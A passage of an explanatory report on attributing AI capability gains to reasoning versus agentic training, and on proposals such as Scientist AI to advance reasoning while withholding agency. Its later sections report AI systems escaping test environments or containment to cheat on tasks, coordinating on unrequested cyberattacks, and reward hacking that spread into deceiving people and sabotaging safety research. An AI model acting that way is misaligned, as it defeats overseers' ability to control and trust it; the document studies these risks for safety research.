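Separately, the two kinds of training add 10 and 15 points. Combining them adds another 25 points beyond the sum of those gains, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

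*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of image-reading models, explains that this rule is the only one that meets four fairness conditions. Applied to training, the first three would require that the shares add up to the whole gain, that two kinds of training which always contribute equally get equal credit, and that a kind which never contributes gets none. The fourth would require that if we add two tests' scores together, each kind's credit for the combined score equals the sum of its credit for the two tests.

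Reasoning training adds 10 points without agentic training and 35 with it, so the average of 22.5 doesn't match its effect on any of these models. Dropping agentic training from the full recipe would lose 40 points, not 27.5, and dropping reasoning training would lose 35. These losses add up to 75 points, more than the total gain, because both include the whole bonus from combining the two kinds of training.

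The size of the bonus also depends on the scale. Reasoning's share of the gain ranges from 20% to 70% if we measure in percentage points, but only from 39% to 49% if we count doublings of the success rate. The second range is narrower because the two effects roughly multiply. From a baseline of 10%, reasoning alone doubles the success rate and agentic training alone raises it 2.5 times. Multiplying the two effects would give 50%, not far from the actual 60%.

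The bonus can be negative, too. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate two sets of recorded agent attempts. In the first set, of 300,000 attempts, the agent could search and edit a project but not run its code. In the second, of 13,000, it could also run the code. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 57.5% after training on the first set alone, 55.7% after the second alone and 62.2% after both. What seems to be the same model scored about 7% before training on the SWE-Gym bug fixes described earlier. If we use that as the starting score, the set counted first is credited with about 50 points and the other with about five or six. The Shapley value credits them with 28.5 and 26.7 points, which doesn't show that either set alone produces most of the improvement.

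Researchers have used this method to explain AI progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) adopted it because the effects of computing power, data and better algorithms didn't simply add together in its model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used it to attribute 60–95% of performance gains to computing power and 5–40% to algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements help more at larger scale, so their measured value depends on the model chosen for comparison. The value of agentic training probably also depends on the starting model.

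### Two trends that rise together

The four-copy example assumes that we can see all four copies. The public sees only the models that companies release, and newer ones have usually had more of both kinds of training. Suppose that three successive models received one, two and three units of each, and that their horizons were one, two and four hours. An analyst might fit this equation:

$$\log_2 h = c + aR + bA$$

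Here $h$ is the horizon, $R$ and $A$ are the amounts of reasoning and agentic training, and $a$ and $b$ are their effects. Because $R$ and $A$ are always equal, the data show only that $a + b = 1$. The equation fits perfectly whether reasoning accounts for all, half or none of the growth. Adding more models with equal $R$ and $A$ wouldn't separate the two effects.

The amounts of reasoning and agentic training wouldn't match exactly. But if their correlation across models were 0.98, the variance of each estimated effect would be about 25 times as large as if they were uncorrelated ($1/(1-0.98^2) \approx 25$), so an analyst would need about 25 times as many models to be equally precise. Companies rarely publish these amounts, so analysts often use a model's release date instead, which also reflects everything else that improved.

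The analysis by Ge and colleagues has this problem. Their model is

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\, k\big)$$

where $d$ is the release date, $b$ and $r$ are curves for base ability and reasoning, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their weights, and $k$ is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for others. The data cover 15 leading models. The seven released before September 2024 were not reasoning models, and all but one of the eight released since then were. So $k$ mostly records whether a model is old or new, and the split depends heavily on the shapes assumed for the two curves.

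The model fitted far better with S-shaped curves than with exponential ones. In that fit, reasoning gains begin to slow in June 2026. The paper offers this as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, not a firm forecast. By November, the slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's measurements.

Separating the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms is difficult for the same reason. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), training compute and release date each predicted general ability almost perfectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a simple regression can't easily tell whether compute or algorithms contributed more, because the two probably rose together. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that OpenAI's computing power and its models' time horizons had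 grown at nearly the same constant rate. They had to assume an economic model of research to connect the two.

They also tried to get partly around the problem by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stayed the same and only the computing power changed. The equivalent here would be to compare saved copies of one model from before and after each stage of training. NVIDIA released such copies for *Nemotron-Cascade*, but its stages came in a fixed order, so the copies show only what each stage added in that order.

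### Studies that change one thing at a time

Several recent experiments vary a single feature of training, which avoids the correlation problem for that feature.

The clearest result on the number of turns comes from maths rather than code. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with a Python tool. It allowed one copy 10 tool calls per attempt during training and another copy 50, and kept everything else the same. When the test allowed 256 calls, the 50-call copy solved 83.0% of the problems and the 10-call copy solved 77.7%. When the test allowed only two, the 50-call copy solved 32.3% and the 10-call copy solved 51.5%. Training with more turns can therefore look helpful or harmful, depending on how many calls the test allows.

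Zhu and colleagues found a similar dependence across four kinds of task. Their varying turn limit, described earlier, beat a fixed one by 7.5 points on average when the test allowed a quarter of the turns, but by only about 1.3 points when the test allowed all of them.

Multi-turn practice can even make a model worse at multi-turn work. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained copies of another small Qwen model on about 700 examples of calling software tools, either all single-turn or all multi-turn. The original model scored 22.7% on multi-turn work, compared with 20.2% for the copy trained on single-turn examples and 15.9% for the copy trained on multi-turn ones. The researchers suspect that mistakes had built up in the longer examples, so the result may reflect the quality of the data more than its format. Each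 copy's score also comes from a single training run.

Ludwig's team provides the best evidence on software agents, though the two sets of attempts used for training differed greatly in size. When the researchers stopped the fully trained agent from running code, its score fell from 62.2% to 57.7%, almost exactly what it had scored after training on the first set alone. The second set seems to have improved the agent's use of test results more than its repairs.

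*Beyond Code Pairs* (2025) describes a closer comparison on a narrower task, translating Fortran programs into C++. Removing the results of running code from the training conversations, but keeping the turns, lowered the share of translations that passed the tests only from 74.10% to 73.93%.

Both of those models learned by imitation. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a suitable comparison for reinforcement learning. Two agents get another try after a failure, but only one sees the failed patch and the test feedback during training. Both see that information when tested. Comparing them separates the effect of learning from evidence of failure and the effect of having more attempts.

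The test conditions have to match because feedback helps even without training. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a small Llama model solved 77 of 164 short programming problems, and 94 when it could run its code and revise it.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained four versions of a Qwen model to imitate the same recorded terminal sessions, cut off after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. With eight attempts at each task, the four versions solved 24, 25, 29 and 26 tasks at least once. The number of successful attempts in which the agent recovered from a visible failure rose from 61 to 83, and nearly all of that increase had appeared by the 12,000-token version. That fits the idea that long practice teaches recovery. But the longer sessions also gave the model more text to learn from, and training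 took five times as long at 16,000 tokens as at 4,000, so length wasn't the only difference.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) varied task length. A very small model trained on four-step tasks completed all 20 four-step test tasks, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with 16. A copy trained on 16-step tasks completed 17 of the 20 longest test tasks, so the model could learn the longer tasks but hadn't learned them from short ones. The experiment didn't test whether a larger model would generalise better.

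None of these studies varies the subject, number of turns, feedback and length together, which would be needed to find out, for example, whether feedback matters only when the model has enough turns to use it.

### A factorial experiment

The four-copy experiment proposed earlier would compare kinds of training, such as agentic repair and maths without tools, that differ in several features. A factorial version would vary these features separately, testing every combination.

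| Feature | Settings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, software or office work | An olympiad problem, the calendar bug or a year of invoices |
| Turns | One answer, or up to 50 actions | Write the patch at once, or explore the project first |
| Execution feedback | Absent or present | The model does or doesn't see what the calendar program prints |
| Length | Few necessary steps, or many | Fix one function, or fix it and update everything that calls it |

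A single-turn task can't include feedback on the model's answer, but its prompt can include the output of a failing test. A multi-turn task without execution feedback would let the agent search and edit but block any command that runs the project, as Ludwig's team did. The researchers could measure a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions an ideal solver would need, following *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). A simple task would then not count as long just because an agent spent 50 steps on it.

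Three subjects and two settings for everything else make 24 combinations. Training each one three times, with different random seeds, takes 72 runs from one starting model. Every run helps to measure every feature, so to estimate the effect of turns, researchers would compare all 36 single-turn runs with all 36 multi-turn ones. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, the 95% margin on that comparison would be about 0.9 points. Comparing three runs with three others would give a margin of about 3.2 points.

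The experiment would also show when one feature changes the effect of another. In the invented four-copy example, researchers would report the 25-point bonus as a separate finding, without having to divide it. To measure such a bonus for reasoning and agentic training, they would have to add copies that received both, in each order, and copies that received only one, using the same total compute. Without equal compute, the combination might do better only because it involved more training.

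Equal compute is hard to arrange. According to *Rufus-Air*, each learning signal takes far more compute for a coding agent than for reasoning or ordinary coding, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls before the tests run. Its developers used about 4,000 of their agent tasks and left another 10,000 unused. A multi-turn copy would see far fewer tasks than a single-turn copy if both had equal compute, and would get far more compute if both had equal numbers of tasks. A careful study would report both comparisons, since matching compute helps a developer decide what to spend money on, while matching tasks comes closer to measuring what a task teaches.

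The turn limit raises a similar problem. In *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, a run that allowed 75 turns from the start did no better early on than one limited to 25, and then got worse. Raising the limit as the model improved worked better. A fixed limit of 50 could therefore make multi-turn training look less effective than it would be with a well-tuned limit.

The researchers would also need to keep the harness the same, at least within each subject. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents tended to do better after training in harnesses that gave them more information. Test settings also affect scores. In the tool-calling study by Liu and colleagues, changing the random seed at test time moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3 points, and changing the layout of the conversation history moved them by 6 to 8. A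 slightly better system prompt helped one model about as much as reinforcement learning typically did.

Even a well-run experiment might miss a feature that matters. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what agents saw in training made them more robust in unfamiliar kinds of task. Real repositories are full of irrelevant information, so it could account for some of the effect we credit to turns or feedback. The results also might not hold for the largest models, because 72 runs would be affordable only with a fairly small one.

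### What developers would have to disclose

For the leading models, outsiders can't run this experiment at all. They would need an account of each training stage that describes the tasks instead of labelling them "reasoning" or "agentic". For each stage, developers would have to publish:

- how many tasks it included, in which subjects, and how long they would take a person
- how many attempts the model made at each, with what limits on turns and tokens
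- what the model could see and run during an attempt, and how the reward worked
- how much compute the stage used, and where it came in the sequence
- which other models' attempts the model had imitated beforehand
- scores before and after the stage, on the same tests with the same prompts and harness

With this information, readers could classify coding RL as either reasoning or agentic training and work out each category's share of the credit themselves. Some developers of open models already publish much of it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* gives the number of attempts per task, the turn limit and the context length for its software agent training. *Rufus-Air* names its sources of tasks and compares the model after the coding-agent stage with the checkpoint that stage started from.

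The tests should cover all three subjects. METR's suite consists almost entirely of software tasks, so relying on it alone would probably bias the credit for a longer time horizon towards coding RL.

Disclosure would solve the labelling problem, but comparing scores before and after a stage still measures only the stage's effect in the order the developer chose. To learn what agentic training would have added without the reasoning training before it, someone has to train a model that skips the reasoning training. Developers could do this on a smaller model and publish the results, or release the saved models from each stage so that others could do it.

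## Whether reasoning can be advanced while agency is withheld

Some researchers want AI to help with science and analysis but would delay systems that pursue long tasks on their own, at least until people know how to control them. A developer could attempt this by continuing reasoning training and postponing agentic training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), treats these as separate kinds of reinforcement learning, but coding RL can fit both descriptions, which makes the plan hard to carry out. When a model fixes the calendar bug in a terminal, tests check its answer, as in reasoning training, and it uses tools to reach that answer, as in agentic training.

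### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the kinds of loss of control they fear require an AI with three properties: intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (ways of acting on the world). They want to develop intelligence, eliminate goal-directedness and keep affordances to a minimum.

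The proposed design has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The system keeps no memory between questions. Scientists could use it to find experiments that would distinguish between competing theories, and run those experiments themselves. It could also check the actions that other AI agents propose, and help with research on building more advanced AI safely.

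A maintainer of the calendar program might ask the system whether the statement "If I merge this patch, some reminders will go out at the wrong time" is true. The system would return a probability, perhaps with an explanation, and would not edit anything. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the Montreal organisation that Bengio founded to build the system, explains that the training data separates facts from claims. The data would record a user's complaint about late meetings as something the user said, and the output of running the export as a fact.

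The training rule that matters most for coding RL is "consequence-invariance". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a ban on any training signal that favours a model because of what its outputs bring about. The rule excludes the multi-turn training described earlier, but it doesn't obviously exclude learning from code. A model could learn to predict which patches in a fixed collection pass their tests. It would be rewarded for accurate predictions, whereas a coding agent is rewarded for making the tests pass.

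The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous model:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous models in any group when untrained models are grouped by how well they already fit the training objective. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous model would be at most one in a million. Rewarding outcomes could make $C$ very large, because training would then search for models that steer events. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small under their rules, but acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. The bound doesn't cover misuse or agents that someone builds around the model.

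Most of the published progress is theoretical. The 2026 paper lists what the data-sorting step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and leaves much of the empirical testing to future work. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, a small budget for competing with the leading developers.

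According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the organisation's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, and a complete alternative might come later. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch and a predictor that forecasts the consequences. In the near term, then, Scientist AI would supervise coding agents rather than replace them.

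The near-term guardrail may not be free of agentic training either. The 2025 plan was to fine-tune an existing leading model, and by late 2026 such a model has probably already been through coding RL. Bengio and colleagues also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because otherwise the agent could get around it. The household-chores experiment is somewhat encouraging, since practice at choosing between actions improved the model's judgement much more than its ability to do the chores. NVIDIA's stage-by-stage scores are less encouraging. Training on maths and contest coding did little for repository repair, so a guardrail for software would probably need training on software work.

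### The tool-AI objection

The idea of a powerful AI that only advises is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky, then known mainly for evaluating charities, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that such "tool AIs" would lose out to agents because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

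The argument about usefulness is that human approval slows an agent down, because the slowest step limits any process. Suppose the calendar agent takes 60 actions at five seconds each, and a maintainer spends 30 seconds approving each one. The job takes 35 minutes, and an infinitely fast model would save only five minutes. The maintainer will be tempted to approve actions in batches or stop reading them. Gwern warns that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, so keeping a human in the loop may provide less safety than it seems to.

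Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns and infers better if it can choose what to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent with enough training data should do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever acting helps, because it can always decline to act and give advice instead. Some of the coding evidence fits this. For example, GPT-5-nano succeeded at fixing bugs when it could explore the projects itself but failed when it received the files in one long prompt.

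However, the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and real training budgets are limited. In the *ASTER* maths experiment, allowing more tool calls in training made the model worse at working with very few. Gwern does state the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and the *ASTER* model evidently hadn't learned this.

Another reply is that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of text, and agentic training adds comparatively little. Kimi-Dev fits this view, since most of its head start as an agent seems to have come from mid-training. But that mid-training included simulated agent sessions, which may have produced much of the benefit.

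Many of Gwern's examples are also modest kinds of agency, such as choosing which part of an input to attend to or which data to train on. A system could do these things without pursuing a project for days. Bengio and colleagues allow their predictor to use tools if doing so makes the answer to the current question more accurate and doesn't train the predictor to influence the world. Any larger plan would be in separate code that people can inspect. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that tools must be less intelligent, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure to let the system act.

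In later versions of the objection, the boundary won't hold even if developers want it to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues that AIs behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. It cites o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. An older post, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge.

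Bengio and colleagues accept part of this. They say requests for action plans could bring back some of the risks of agents, and that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. They propose that another copy of the system estimate the harm from each answer and block the dangerous ones. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

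### Four places to draw the line

Developers who keep using today's language models but want to withhold agency would have to decide how much coding RL to allow. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | Benefit kept | Agency that gets through | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coding RL | Help with maths and science, and any coding learned from text | Long-task habits learned from other work | Anyone able to retrain the model |
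| Single-turn repair without tools | Diagnoses and patches for people to test | A head start in becoming an agent | Anyone able to retrain it, with fewer examples |
| Tools, but with a cap on turns or task length | Debugging with real test results | Skill at short tasks, and some skill at longer ones | Anyone able to retrain it, or a user who keeps restarting it |
| Full training with restricted use | Potentially all of it | All the competence, behind a barrier | The provider, or anyone with the weights |

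Excluding all coding RL is the simplest rule to state, but it probably wouldn't be enough to withhold agency, because training on office work also made a model better at software repairs. A developer would also have to exclude long office tasks, and probably web research and customer service.

A ban on reinforcement learning would also fail to stop models from learning agency by imitation. In the *daVinci-Dev* comparison, a base model with no coding RL became a capable software agent by imitating recorded attempts. Such recordings can also be mixed into ordinary text much earlier in training. A workable rule would therefore have to cover what the training data contains as well as how the reward works.

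Allowing single-turn repair would preserve more of the benefit than its name suggests, because an ordinary program can supply the steps the model doesn't take. Kimi-Dev's pipeline solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified this way. Anyone can read such a program before it runs, which is close to the Scientist AI proposal to place agency in inspectable code.

But a pipeline can only follow steps that someone anticipated, and Kimi-Dev fixed the SymPy bug described earlier only when it ran as an agent. Later agents have also scored far higher than 60%. Under the rule, a model could still be a useful bug-fixing assistant, but it would be unable to do much of the work that is hard to plan in advance.

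**Capping turns or task length** has some support from the advocates. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead an AI can plan, to make complex and dangerous plans harder. A cap on turns is a crude way to do that, since a single command can run a script that edits 100 files, and a model can plan a year's work in one answer. It may also withhold little agency. In *ASTER*, a copy of the model trained with at most 10 tool calls came within about five points of a copy trained with up to 50 when the test allowed plenty of calls.

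Capping task length may work better. The very small model that trained on four-step tasks mostly failed at longer ones, but no one has shown that this holds for a large model. Users could also join short tasks together to do long ones. If a model completes 90% of its short tasks, it will complete a chain of ten about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). If a person or a test catches most of the errors between tasks and raises each success rate to 99%, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. A model that is reliable at short tasks can therefore complete long ones with a fairly simple harness.

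**Training fully and restricting use** gives up the least capability and relies the most on enforcement. A provider can limit which tools a hosted model may call, end sessions after an hour, require approval for risky commands or add a guardrail like LawZero's. It can adjust these limits as evidence comes in, whereas it can't easily add skills it never trained. But because the limits are easy to change, a provider under commercial pressure can remove them quickly. They also stop applying if the weights are released or stolen, since whoever holds the weights can run the model in any harness.

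### Adding agency later

Withholding agentic training works only if agency is hard to add afterwards. Kimi-Dev suggests it isn't, since the model needed only 100 recorded agent attempts to match its base model's best score. A developer can keep a model's weights private and decline to offer fine-tuning. If it releases the weights, as several leading Chinese developers do, it can't control what others add.

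Companies already retrain open-weight models for long tasks. The legal AI company Harvey and the firm Fireworks trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for "long-horizon legal work". Thomson Reuters argues in a technical report that a wide range of institutions can reach leading performance by further training open-weight models. Both cases show that capable outsiders have a commercial reason to try turning a pure reasoning model into an agent. They don't show how much that would cost, because Moonshot AI had been training its models as agents well before K3.

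Adapting a model to act as an agent with little training usually depends on having another agent to copy. Kimi-Dev, daVinci-Dev and the office-work model all imitated other models' recorded attempts. If one developer withholds agentic training while its competitors continue, anyone with its model's weights can get demonstrations elsewhere. There would have been no such demonstrations if every developer had withheld agentic training from the start, but people have already published large collections of them.

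Training a model to act as an agent can be inexpensive even without another model to copy. DeepSWE-Preview was trained with reinforcement learning alone, which took six days on 64 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that is less than $30,000. The starting model already had some ability as an agent, so a model with no agentic training would probably have needed more compute.

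Evidence also suggests that withholding agentic training has some effect. Yandex's reasoning-trained model made a weaker agent than a Qwen model after the same introductory training, so good reasoning doesn't seem to produce agency automatically. But the developers closed most of that gap just by adding tool-use examples, so leaving them out seems to make developing an agent slower and more expensive rather than prevent it.

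Delaying agents could even do harm. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if people improve AI planners while restricting agents, the agents that eventually arrive will have much better planners to draw on. It suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planners, so that society meets agents while they are still weak. This assumes that someone will build the agents anyway and that nobody will use the delay well, but advocates of Scientist AI want to use it to develop guardrails.

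The coding experiments suggest a fairly small overhang in one narrow case. Kimi-Dev's earlier training helped it adapt faster than its base model, but it performed no better once both had trained on many good agent attempts. This is weak evidence about the overhang in a model with several more years of progress in science and planning, which is the case the essay is about.

### Ability to act and willingness to misbehave

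The four rules limit what a model can do, or what its users may do with it. None directly limits agency in the sense of a disposition to pursue goals that nobody assigned, although much of the concern about agents is about that disposition. A model could be very good at long software tasks and still stop whenever it was told to, or barely able to finish a task and still try to deceive its users.

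Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, from November 2025, shows that coding RL can change a model's disposition. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat its reward and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either.

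The researchers then changed the model's training instructions so that cheating no longer seemed connected to wider misbehaviour. The model cheated as often as before, but the bad behaviour spread much less. Because its tendency to deceive people fell without a loss of skill at gaming tests, a rule that limits skill may miss what matters most about disposition.

This affects the choice between the four rules. Models can also cheat on some single-turn tests, so removing the tools wouldn't remove the problem. An agent trained on tests that are hard to cheat might pick up fewer bad habits than a single-turn model trained on tests that are easy to cheat. The study doesn't compare the two formats. Because the researchers supplied hints, it shows what can happen rather than how often it happens in ordinary training.

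Bengio hypothesizes more generally that a system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were still pursuing whatever its training rewarded, and that it also picks up human goals from the human writing it first learned from. He uses these hypotheses to explain incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. If these hypotheses are right, reasoning training also carries some of the risk, because it uses rewards too. That is a reason to change how models learn, as Scientist AI would, instead of just removing the agentic tasks.

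Limits on competence would still be useful, because they affect how much harm a model with a bad disposition can do. A model that cheats in a single answer can mislead whoever reads it, while the agents in the 2026 incidents could carry out an attack over many steps.

### The price of giving up coding RL

Software is one of the main things that businesses pay AI companies for, so a developer that gave up coding RL would lose a good part of that market. In one *MirrorCode* task, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the biology toolkit for $251. Epoch AI's estimate of an engineer's time on the same job comes to between $8,000 and $68,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Few tasks come with such a precise specification, so the saving is not typical, but customers will still want whatever savings they can get.

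Coding RL also speeds up AI research, much of which is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. A company that gave it up would sell a weaker product and improve its next model more slowly than competitors that kept it. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure themselves. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, far more than anyone has invested in it, and say that competition between companies and countries is selecting for more autonomous systems.

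They reply in part that the faster research is itself dangerous. They count programming among the skills that would make an uncontrolled AI harmful, and cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. Given those odds, they argue, the precautionary principle applies and it is reasonable to give up some revenue. They also expect a non-agentic system to provide many of the benefits people value most, such as medical research, and hope this would make it easier for governments to agree on limits.

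These are reasons for society to accept the cost, but they give a single company little reason to accept it alone, which is why the advocates call for global coordination. The promise of comparable scientific benefits is also untested, because no one has built a full-scale Scientist AI. It is easier to persuade a company to adopt a guardrail, since the company can add one to a coding agent without giving up the agent's revenue.

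The cost also depends on which rule a developer chooses. Allowing only single-turn repair in a pipeline would keep some of the income from fixing routine bugs but lose most of the income from long projects like the biology toolkit. Those projects save customers the most labour, and they are the kind of work the proposal is meant to delay.
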